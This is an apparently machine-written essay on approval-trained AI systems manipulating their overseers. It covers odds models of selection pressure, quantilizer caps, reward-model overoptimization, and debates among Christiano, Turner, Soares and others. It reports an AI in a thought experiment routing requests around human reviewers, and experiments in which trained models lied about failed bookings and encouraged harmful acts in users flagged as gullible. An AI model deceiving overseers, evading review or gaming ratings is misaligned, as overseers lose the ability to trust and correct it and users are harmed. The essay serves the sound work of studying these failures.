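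However, an expected penalty doesn't show whether some lies always escape detection, so a developer needs to know which lies the detector misses as well as how many. Suppose lying has an advantage of 1 point before any penalty, and the detector from the hidden-error example, which catches four cases in five, gives it an expected penalty of 4 points. If the detector misses lies at random, lying has a net advantage of −3, so training almost eliminates it. But if the detector always misses one wording, which accounts for a fifth of all lies, that wording keeps its full advantage. It starts at 0.12% of replies and, with all other lies blocked, grows to about 15% at $1/b = 5$.

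The odds formula also applies to each prompt separately, so training can affect two models with the same average rate very differently. If a model manipulates 1% of the time on every prompt, its rate rises to 60% at $1/b = 5$. If it instead always manipulates on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, its rate stays at 1%, because multiplying zero odds by 148 still gives zero.

### Quantilizers put a cap on the rate

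Developers can instead limit how much more common any single action may become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this in a paper on quantilizers, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015) and she presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would probably take. It ranks these actions by score and samples at random from the top fraction $q$.

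Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition, from which the cap follows in two steps. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction, which has a total probability of $q$, and divides what is left by $q$ so that the probabilities again add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

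$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If $M$ is the set of manipulative actions and their total base probability is $e$, adding up this inequality gives

$$\sum_{a \in M} Q(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a \in M} D(a) \;=\; \frac{e}{q}$$

With a base rate of 0.1%, sampling from the top 10% limits manipulation to 1%, and sampling from the top 1% limits it to 10%. Sampling from the top 0.1% raises the cap to 100%, so it sets no limit. The cap holds even if every manipulative action is at the top of the ranking and nobody can recognize any of them, so it doesn't depend on patches. Best-of-n sampling obeys the same bound with $q = 1/n$, since its rate is at most $ne$. In contrast, the trained policy in the table made lying 60 times as common at $1/b = 5$, because the KL penalty limits only the average change.

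Limiting manipulation this way weakens performance. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random action from the top 10% scores on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%. Each step allows ten times as much manipulation but improves the average score by less than one standard deviation. A quantilizer that meets a strict cap will also rarely find an unusually good action, because it chooses at random within the top fraction.

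Carey compared quantilizers with imitation of human play and with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simple games with flawed scoring. In the walking game, the score rewarded leaning forward, so reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the true objective in all three games. One quantilizer, with $q$ at 0.01, did much better than imitation in the walking game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. In these small tests, most of the safety came from staying close to human behavior, and the extra optimization added little.

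The guarantee is also weaker over many decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An assistant with a 1% chance of manipulating its overseer in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The cap also depends on the base distribution, so a quantilizer based on the behavior of salespeople could have a high rate of manipulation even before any selection.

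### What approval leaves out

A rate of manipulation doesn't measure how good the work is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a score that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because any omitted attribute above its minimum uses resources that the robot could spend on an attribute in the score.

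Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of a state is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. Suppose the score includes only the first two, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system then raises each of those two to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the real total falls from 20 to 14.1. Under stronger conditions, which include attributes that can become extremely bad, they prove that the real value eventually falls below any chosen level.

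For an approval-trained assistant, the omitted attribute could be the accuracy of whatever the overseer can't check. The model predicts that accuracy will suffer if it competes with something the overseer does rate, such as speed or reassurance. Otherwise, reducing accuracy wouldn't raise the score. The theorem also assumes that optimization continues until the score can't be improved further.

Repeated patching can work in the same model. If the person can replace the score at regular intervals, and always includes the attributes that matter most at that point, each round improves the real outcome. This holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough between corrections, wastes no resources and leaves the person free to correct it, and if the person can see the current state. The overseer of a manipulative assistant may not be able to see it, and then improvement is no longer guaranteed.

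### When the grader makes rare, enormous errors

Let $V$ be the real value of a reply and $X$ the grader's error, so the approval score is $U = V + X$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether training on $U$ with a KL penalty also improves $V$ depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, and real value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises $V$ without limit, even though the grader is imperfect. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while producing no more real value than the starting model. To construct such a policy, Kwa and colleagues take all the replies that score above some huge threshold $t$ and give them a total probability of $c/t$, where $c$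 is fixed. These replies add at least about $c$ to the average score. As $t$ grows, they become rarer and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

With $c = 10$, the policy would give replies that score over 1,000 about 1% of the time, or over 10,000 about 0.1% of the time. As exploitation becomes rarer, each instance becomes more extreme, so a developer who counted only incidents would think the model was improving. Kwa and colleagues emphasize that such policies exist but that training won't necessarily find them. Limiting individual ratings rules them out. Hugh's scale is limited in this way because it runs from 0 to 1, but the limit wouldn't prevent the growth in the earlier table, where the advantage was only one point.

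They also examined the tails of two open reward models by scoring random and model-written text and searching for strings with unusually high scores. Most results looked light-tailed. The best string they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. In the earlier table, going from 1% to 60% manipulation took a KL divergence of only 2.1. The KL penalty is therefore a poor defense against bad behavior that the starting model already shows, although it works well against exploits that the model would almost never produce.

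The theorem's reassuring result assumes that the grader's error is light-tailed and independent of the real value, and independence is the less plausible assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it, and manipulation is an obvious reason why they would. An assistant gains approval by hiding an error message only when something has gone wrong, so the grader's error is largest where the real value is low. The reassuring result then doesn't apply, even if the errors are light-tailed.

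### Experiments on reward-model overoptimization

The best-known measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized language models against one reward model and judged the results with another, the "gold" model, which stood in for the true objective. As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the curve

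$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The curve returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, about 2.7 times as far out, and by then the model has lost everything it gained. Measuring optimization by distance fits the earlier theory, since *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence of the best policy never falls as pressure rises.

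Two of the findings bear on the dispute about capability. Larger policies performed better overall, but the gap between the two scores at a given distance was about the same as for smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. In this setup, a more capable model was no better at exploiting its grader. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty, which can keep a policy near its start, didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

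Later research extended the result to methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods well, with GPT-4 judging the replies. Preference-trained models tend to exploit the appeal of long replies, so the researchers also tried correcting for length. Overoptimization continued and may have become worse. Yudkowsky would expect it to continue after such a patch, although the result doesn't identify another feature that replaced length.

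*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the scaling law. They trained graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on feedback from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. Their version of the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, for both best-of-n sampling and exponential weighting. The harm from optimization therefore depends on both how well developers have trained the grader and how hard they optimize.

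None of these experiments measured manipulation. A falling gold score could come from padding, repetition or confident nonsense, and the gold model can itself be wrong. The experiments support the general claim that optimizing an imperfect grader can eventually do harm, but they can't show whether that harm would consist of misleading an overseer.

### How capability affects the rate

A more capable AI may undergo more selection, either because it compares more plans or because its developers train it for longer. In the models, this means a larger $n$ or a larger $1/b$, which increases manipulation only where the net approval advantage is positive.

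Capability may also change the advantage $A$. The odds formula contains only the ratio $A/b$, so increasing the advantage of steering by 60% at $1/b = 5$ leads to the same 75% as raising the pressure $1/b$ to 8. But the advantage can also shrink. An assistant that installs software successfully has no failure to hide, and its honest report already earns high approval. If capable assistants also help the overseer check the work, the expected penalty for manipulation goes up. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these effects is larger.

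Of the problems Yudkowsky's argument raises, patches handle new channels worst. Suppose developers have blocked lying, omission and steering, and a more capable model discovers selective testing, which has an advantage of 1 point. If the model does this in 0.01% of replies before training, the rate rises to about 1.5% at $1/b = 5$ and 23% at $1/b = 8$. A behavior that the starting model never produces stays at zero however strong the selection pressure, because best-of-n sampling and exponential weighting can only select from what the model already produces. This limit does not apply to an agent that invents plans and searches through them.

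The exponential model also assumes that training can adjust each kind of reply independently, so a penalty on lying has no effect on the advantage of omission or steering. In a neural network, the same parameters produce all these replies, so a penalty on one may change the others. Suppose lying has an expected penalty of 4 points and steering has an advantage of 1 point. If more than a quarter of the penalty carries over to steering, steering's net advantage becomes negative, and further training makes steering less frequent even though nobody wrote a patch for it.

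## The reply that learned agents do not search for gaps in their own constraints

An agent that invents its own plans and takes the one with the highest expected approval may find gaps in its constraints even if nobody gave it a reason to look. The main reply to Yudkowsky is that a learned agent need not choose its plans this way. Its defenders give different reasons. Christiano wants the overseer to approve each step of the agent's reasoning, while Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes want the present, unmanipulated overseer to judge its plans. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, relies on what the agent values, and Stuart Armstrong relies on how it generalizes from corrections.

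### Approval for each step of the reasoning

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and predicting well can become a goal. He might run a calculation because it will improve his predictions, whether or not Hugh would want him to. In 2014 Christiano proposed applying the same rule inside Arthur, so that he runs a calculation only if Hugh would rate that decision highly.

The failed software installation shows how this could help. Suppose Hugh would give 8 points to a report built on selective checks, because he wouldn't notice what they leave out, and 6 points to a plain report of the failure. If Arthur compares only finished reports, he picks the selective one. But to write it, he has to look for checks that would pass despite the failure, and Hugh would disapprove of that step if he understood it. If Arthur's steps need approval too, he never looks for such checks, so he never writes the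 selective report. Hugh would still misjudge that report if he saw it, but no part of Arthur's reasoning is aimed at exploiting the error.

However, Hugh can misjudge steps as well as reports. He might approve "Choose the checks that finish fastest" because it sounds harmless, without realizing that those checks skip the broken component. A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it only moves Hugh's errors down a level. A defender answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the options, but conceded that a long enough search will find options he misjudges even if that process is stupid.

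Arthur also could never start if every computation needed approval first, because he has to compute something to decide whether Hugh would approve of a step. Christiano accepted this. At the lowest level, Arthur follows program instructions or simple heuristics, which he has because they tend to produce behavior that Hugh approves of. In a neural network, training selects those heuristics by their results, and Hugh never reviews them individually.

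Christiano first thought this ruled out some ways of building Arthur. He wrote that if developers searched through candidate agents as black boxes, judging them only by their behavior, they would have very crude control over how the agent they selected used its intelligence. He withdrew that conclusion in a later note, writing that developers probably could build approval-directed agents through powerful black-box search or gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's parameters. His priority was to make this work or find out exactly what prevented it. Today's assistants are trained by gradient descent, so the reply depends heavily on his later view, but the note says only that he expected this to be possible and doesn't give a method.

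### Does a small rate correct itself?

Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, Arthur can't use all of his intelligence, because Hugh won't approve of plans he can't appreciate. If Arthur misunderstands Hugh, Arthur will probably be useless rather than hostile, and Hugh can reduce the risk by approving of the action "consult Hugh".

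Christiano allowed for one dangerous exception, in which the designers accidentally specified some other intelligent overseer. That overseer would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would notice the bug and fix it. Christiano thought this unlikely, because a botched description of Hugh probably doesn't describe another mind of similar intelligence.

A more ordinary exception, and one that matters more for manipulation, is that Hugh can approve of concealment without knowing it. Christiano expected Hugh to notice a mistake quickly unless he deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. But if Hugh rates work superficially and likes confident summaries, he may get careless work with a confident summary, and then he has no reason to look further.

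In 2017 Christiano gave a stronger argument, based on corrigibility. He used the term broadly, for an AI that helps its overseers stay informed about it, find its mistakes and correct them. An AI that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly can still know that the overseer would want it to understand them better. It therefore helps the overseer improve it, and it builds successors that fit those preferences more closely than it does. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, instead of along a balance beam. By contrast, an AI that accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term values becomes its overseer's adversary as soon as those values differ slightly from the overseer's.

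For manipulation in particular, Christiano argued that judging whether someone is being misled is easier than devising a scheme to mislead them, so an AI that could devise the scheme should also be able to predict that Hugh would object to it. Yudkowsky had suggested that such judgments seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano disagreed and expected the prediction to become more reliable as AI systems became more capable.

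A simple model shows what this argument needs. Suppose that in each round of retraining, selection for approval multiplies the remaining manipulation by $g$, and corrections then remove a share $c$ of it. While the rate $m$ is small,

$$m_{t+1} = g(1-c)\,m_t$$

The rate shrinks if $g(1-c)$ is below 1. If it starts at 1% and corrections remove half of it each round, after ten rounds it falls to about 0.06% when $g$ is 1.5, but rises to about 9% when $g$ is 2.5. Christiano argues that a corrigible AI makes $c$ large because it points out its own faults.

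But $c$ can differ between channels. An assistant that steers Hugh away from every question about its mistakes withholds the help that the argument depends on. If this habit starts at 0.1% and no correction reaches it, a $g$ of 1.5 raises it to about 5.8% in ten rounds, even while the other forms of manipulation disappear. Developers can't simply train for corrigibility either, because they can't measure it reliably. They can see what an AI did, but its motive is much harder to establish.

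Christiano also limited his claim mostly to situations like those in training, and he granted that an AI's learned corrigibility can't protect against failures of the learning itself. For those failures he favored adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them.

### Asking the Hugh who exists now

In 2018, Demski extended an older idea by comparing present and future overseers. An agent that tries to maximize the output of its utility function has a reason to edit the function so that it outputs a larger number. Designers can prevent this by using the current function to score every plan, including the plan to edit the function. A function that counts diamonds gives that plan a low score, because editing the function produces no diamonds. Demski saw approval direction as the same approach with a person in place of the function.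 The present overseer, Hugh, scores the plan to brainwash him and rejects it.

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that people sometimes work this way. He imagined a man, Alex, who is proud of being honest and admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might be sure he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when he considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it and immediately finds the thought unpleasant. He drops the plan, even though the real Hugh would never have found out. In Byrnes's terms, the imagined Hugh evaluates Alex's plans from inside Alex's head.

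Byrnes used the example to argue only that if a few people sometimes behave this way, then a capable mind can, and researchers can try to learn how. He didn't claim that most people behave this way, and he granted that Alex might deceive Hugh after all. He also said he didn't know whether the idea leads to a complete plan for safe AI.

One of the two problems he left open is that the learned stand-in for Hugh may judge plans differently than Hugh would. Alex has a smaller version of this problem because he obeys Hugh as he imagines him, and the real Hugh might care less about honesty than Alex imagines. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good.

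The scheme also limits what the AI can do. Byrnes imagined an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The present Hugh has no idea what that means, and neither does an accurate imitation of him. If the imitation rejects whatever Hugh wouldn't understand, the AI is safe but can't do the job, and if it accepts unfamiliar plans, it can miss manipulation in them.

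Hugh is also vulnerable while he is judging. One critic imagined a simulated Hugh who reads a detailed description of each possible action and sets a dial to show how much he approves, and argued that a search over enough descriptions will find one that brainwashes him. Defenders answered that this happens only if Arthur searches over long sequences of actions rather than single actions, and that the harm would come from describing such a sequence to Hugh, not from carrying it out.

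The wiki editor IssaRice listed the preference for single actions among Christiano's answers to his critics in *Possibility of act-based agents*, and noted that this answer depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes counted something as broad as "help me stay in control". The second half of the defense fails for a chatbot because its action is a piece of text, and a reply that misleads Hugh when he reviews it will also mislead him when the chatbot sends it.

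### Valuing honesty instead of good ratings

In 2022 Turner argued that the problem arises when designers make an AI care about evaluations at all. He imagined a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. A boy who cares about her evaluation has a reason to find things that fool her judgment, but a boy who cares about working hard does not, because fooling her doesn't get any work done.

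Turner called the first design "grader optimization". One part of the system proposes plans and tries to get the highest grade it can from another part. He thought this design was foolish even with a very good grader, because the two parts work against each other. A better planner tries harder to deceive the grader, and the grader has to be right about every plan the planner could invent.

A value doesn't have to meet that standard. In Turner's account, a person's liking for candy consists of thousands of small influences on decisions, such as a tendency to reach for a piece when they see one or to plan a trip to the shop when hungry. If one disappeared, the person would still like candy. They might have no internal measure of satisfaction from candy to maximize. An AI's honesty could similarly be dependable in the situations that come up, even if it is patchy in unusual ones.

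Turner also described how the hard-working boy might think. His friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through mathematics and learn less, so he asks a classmate about a homework problem and starts walking away. He never asks which plan would score best by his own sense of diligence.

The same reasoning would make an honest AI avoid fooling itself. Suppose it values accurate reports and understands how its own thinking works. It can predict that if it looks for arguments that make a selective report feel honest, it will end up writing an inaccurate one, so it has a reason not to look for them.

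This doesn't prevent all mistakes. A commenter pointed out that the boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that the boy could make such a mistake, but thought extreme mistakes were much less likely because the boy wouldn't be searching for them.

The case is harder when an agent has several values and satisfies one by exploiting another. In Turner's example, a person who wants a gold laptop tells himself that buying it will help the economy, so the purchase also appeals to his concern for others. An assistant that values both approval and honesty could do something similar by presenting selective checks as a way to save Hugh's time. Turner expected such motivated reasoning to disappear once an agent became smart enough to settle conflicts between its values. Manipulation might still be common in the less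 capable systems that come first.

### Does this defense cover Arthur?

Turner didn't think so, and counted approval-directed agents among the designs to abandon, at least if they choose from a rich set of actions. He granted that choosing one action at a time leaves far fewer options than choosing whole plans, and that an agent with only a few possible actions would have little room to fool its grader. But if the actions include something as open-ended as writing a three-paragraph description in English, he expected a smart agent to find seriously misleading descriptions.

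He also doubted that a better overseer would solve the problem. He was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. One of Christiano's answers, on IssaRice's list, is that the overseer should be much smarter than the agent being trained, so the two disagree about how large a lead the overseer needs.

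Three years earlier, in 2019, Turner himself had thought that doing whatever a predictor recommends at each step is different from maximizing a signal. He expected errors in the predictor to make Arthur worse at his job but not to turn him against anyone. IssaRice also collected the opposite view, that Arthur still takes the action with the highest score. Critics wanted a mathematical account of anything else he is supposed to do.

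Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Turner's distinction between agents that optimize the output of a grader and agents that don't. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, adopts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds, and then repeats the process. Shah asked why this program doesn't count as optimizing a grader's output, since it keeps the changes it rates as improvements.

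Turner answered that the difference is in which plans the agent proposes. An agent rewarded in training for high evaluations would have learned to propose things like studying the evaluator's code. One rewarded for making diamonds would mostly propose ways to make diamonds, and would fool its evaluator only by accident. Shah replied that the agent's safety then depends on its training, which Turner's argument had set aside. He asked why training wouldn't produce a boy who almost has the right value, such as one who loves difficult work and takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

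Turner and Shah didn't settle the matter. Turner offered several definitions of grader optimization and wasn't satisfied with any of them. Shah said he still had no coherent concept that included approval-directed agents but excluded Turner's program.

For Arthur, the question has a fairly clear answer even without a general definition. Christiano describes Arthur as taking the action with the highest expected rating, so Turner's criticism applies whenever Arthur compares a great many actions. Arthur escapes it only if something keeps misleading actions from coming up, and Christiano wanted approval of the internal steps to do this. Both defenses therefore depend on how the agent comes up with its options, which results from training.

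### Learning the rule behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and later they add rules for other colors. Armstrong suggests that the robot should instead treat each of these patches as an example and work out that it shouldn't break vases.

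Even one patch requires some generalization, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped an AI could generalize much further, inferring a rule such as "don't imprison small children" from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings". He left open whether this was possible, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

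One reason for optimism, which a commenter noted, is that neural networks tend to learn smooth, simple functions before complicated ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break vases unless they are blue", so a network that learned from the first few patches might never learn the loophole. Another commenter thought the example unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break the others.

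The argument works only if the rule people want is the simpler one. If a person rewards an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest rule that fits the data, and that rule gives the AI a reason to seize the button. When a commenter raised this objection, Armstrong accepted it and said he no longer really agreed with his own post.

For manipulation, the competing rules are "report honestly" and "say whatever the rater will approve of". How strongly a learner should favor one over the other follows from Bayes' rule:

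$$\frac{P(\text{please} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{please})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{please})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose the developers have caught and penalized particular cases of lying, omission, flattery and steering. A rule about pleasing the rater and a rule about honesty both forbid all of these cases, so the penalties don't help the learner decide between the two rules. Then suppose the rater gives a high score to a selective report that fooled him. If that score has a probability of 95% under the rule about pleasing the rater and 5% under the rule about honesty, one such example multiplies the odds in favor of pleasing the rater by 19, and two multiply them by 361.

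Developers can counter this pressure if they have some way to find out the truth. They might run the installed program, discover that it doesn't work, and mark down a report that the rater liked. But that correction fits the rule "please whoever gives the final score" as well as it fits honesty, so the outcome depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn. Researchers can test this by correcting one behavior and measuring what happens to other behaviors.

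### Deception assembled from harmless parts

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that even a successful correction would last. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he imagines an AI whose developers have trained it thoroughly against deception. Whenever it starts to think about deceiving someone, an internal mechanism shuts the thought down.

The AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory. It notices that very long instructions lead to long delays. This is because human operators are reviewing the instructions, but the mechanism blocks that thought as a step toward evading review. The developers have also removed the cases where operators rejected its instructions from its memory. From the remaining data, the AI estimates a more than 1% chance that the next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

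It therefore investigates and finds that the delays depend on how unusual the instructions are and on which questions the operators have been asking that day. The mechanism then interrupts again. Another part of the AI, whose job is to get stalled work moving, detects only that a line of reasoning keeps stopping for no apparent reason. It tries a technique that has worked on other problems, translating the problem into an abstract network of nodes and connections and searching for a solution there. Some of the nodes represent operators, and the numbers on their connections represent how carefully each operator checks. The search produces a plan to send a dozen small requests and then submit the long one on a particular weekday.

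The AI has found a way around its reviewers without having a thought that the mechanism flags as deceptive. Checking for problems, investigating delays and restating a question in abstract terms are useful habits. Developers could extend the mechanism to abstract networks, but this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Soares argues that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the world, and that a system good at discovering useful facts will keep rediscovering it.

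This directly challenges Christiano's hope that Hugh can approve each step, because Hugh might well approve every step in the story. It is less damaging to Turner's reply. Soares describes two ways to avoid the problem. One is to build an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, so that it could freely consider whether to deceive and decide against it. An AI that valued honesty strongly enough would be like this. The other is to make sure the AI never combines its habits of thought into deception, which Soares thinks would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than developers have.

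In a discussion of the story, one commenter argued that if the AI wants to act with integrity as much as it wants to finish the bacterium, it will apply its intelligence to both aims and look for subtle ways its plans might mislead someone. Another commenter expected the AI's goal to override its aversion to deception, because inventing something is a concrete goal, whereas training against deception produces scattered flinches that the AI might treat as obstacles once it reflects on them.

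The first commenter answered with a simple utility function. Let $x$ be the share of effort that goes to the task and $1-x$ the share that goes to being honest, and let $k$ measure how productive the AI is at the task. If the AI maximizes

$$\log(kx) + \log(1-x)$$

it splits its effort equally whatever the value of $k$, because $\log(kx) = \log k + \log x$ and the first term is a constant. Becoming ten times better at the task doesn't reduce its effort to be honest. If the AI instead maximizes $kx + (1-x)$, it puts all its effort into the task as soon as $k$ exceeds 1. So greater capability doesn't have to erode honesty, but it can, depending on how training combines the two values.

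Soares calls his story fanciful and expects real AI systems to think in stranger ways. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why the nearest strategy that escapes the flinches would be a translation into networks rather than something more mundane. Soares thought the question was fair but didn't fully answer it. Xu also thought that most people who want to prevent deception would train an AI to report its reasoning faithfully, not just penalize deceptive behavior. Soares doubted that shallow training in honest reporting would hold up any better as the AI's abilities grew.

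### Three places where search can happen

The claim that learned agents don't search for gaps is about the agent's own planning. But training is also a search, because it tries many replies and strengthens those that score well. Developers search too when they patch a model, test it and keep the version that looks best. Yudkowsky's heroin example involves planning and patching. A present-day assistant is subject to training and patching even if it never plans anything.

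| Reply | The agent's planning | The training process | Developers' repeated patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh approves each step of the reasoning | Covered where he judges the steps correctly | Not covered, since training selects the lowest-level heuristics by results | Helped if the agent is corrigible and reports its own faults |
| The present Hugh judges the plan | Covered where the stand-in agrees with him and he isn't fooled | Not covered | Not covered |
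| The agent values honesty | Covered if training produced that value | Partly covered, since the agent produces fewer manipulative replies to select | Not covered |
| The agent infers the rule behind the patches | Covered if it infers the right rule | Covered on the same condition | Helped, since developers need fewer patches |

Turner separated planning from training. When developers reward an agent for touching a diamond, the reward changes how the agent thinks, but the agent needn't want the reward or care about the process that calculates it. This is a good answer to the assumption that a model trained on approval must be scheming to get it, but it doesn't answer the concern about selection. The exponential formula includes no motive, yet when lying and omission were blocked, steering under that formula rose from 0.1% to 75% at a pressure of 8.

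Good values would help by making manipulative replies rarer before selection starts. If an honest model steered Hugh only by accident, in 0.001% of its replies, the same pressure would raise steering to about 2.9%, and a pressure of 12 would raise it to 62%. An agent with no interest in manipulation can therefore become manipulative if training keeps rewarding its accidental steering, although strongly held values might resist the change in ways the formula doesn't include.

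Turner also objected to treating training as a process that finds the best-scoring policy. As evidence he pointed to distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small network can end up with a lower training error than it reaches when developers train it directly, so direct training must have missed better settings. Shah thought the idealized picture was still a decent first approximation. If Turner is right, real training may still increase manipulation, but by less than the formula predicts.

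Patching selects differently, because developers keep the versions in which they see nothing wrong. Suppose that 40% of the versions they might train are honest, 50% manipulate people in ways their tests detect, and 10% do so in ways the tests miss. If they retrain until a version passes, the chance of ending up with a manipulative model falls from 60% to 20%. But the chance of ending up with undetected manipulation doubles, from 10% to 20%, even if no agent planned it and training didn't favor it. To reduce the chance of undetected manipulation, they need a test that catches what the earlier ones miss.

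## Experiments that train on approval while filtering out manipulation

Filtering training data has much the same problem as retraining a model until it passes tests, because the manipulation that remains may be whatever the filter can't recognize. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on approval from simulated users, then repeated the training while another model removed harmful conversations. In one of their four settings, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about a failed booking, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is direct evidence of displacement, although it comes from a single setting with simulated users.

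### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only examples labeled good or bad, not paired comparisons. The updated model started the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

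The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | A problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for carrying on | To encourage the behavior, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistant | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Not mentioning that the booking tool failed | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the failure |
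| Advice on a risky action | Doubts about trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions and its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In another setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an essential drug probably wouldn't matter much.

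Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the problem isn't peculiar to Llama. They tuned the training less carefully for these models and regard the resulting rates of harm as lower bounds. The results therefore can't establish whether larger models manipulate more.

These users are also much worse overseers than Hugh, because they react immediately and can't see that the booking failed. In the therapy setting, the researchers even told the rating model that the user wanted encouragement, for example to overspend. That setting shows that a model's safety training can fail when ratings favor harmful replies, but the researchers built that preference into the ratings.

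### Two percent of users

In reality, many people with a gambling problem would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Exploitable users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The model also received notes that described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

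Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and treat everyone else appropriately. The researchers illustrated this with a man who had been shouting at his staff and his wife, changing only the notes on his character. The trained model offered him help with the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

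The exponential-weighting model predicts this kind of targeting, and an average rate of manipulation would hide it. In a post of the same title, the researchers report that exploitable users suffered almost as much harm when they were rare as when they were common. They suggest that the harm depends on the number of exploitable users in the data, not their share. A company with a million rated conversations would have 20,000 examples from a 2% minority.

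Targeting does require some way to recognize these users. In follow-up experiments, half the users were exploitable and the researchers varied the clues:

- When the only clue was a favorite color, red for exploitable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target them faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first.
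- When the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in a single turn but managed it in two.
- When there was no difference at the start, the model had to rely on the user's second message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

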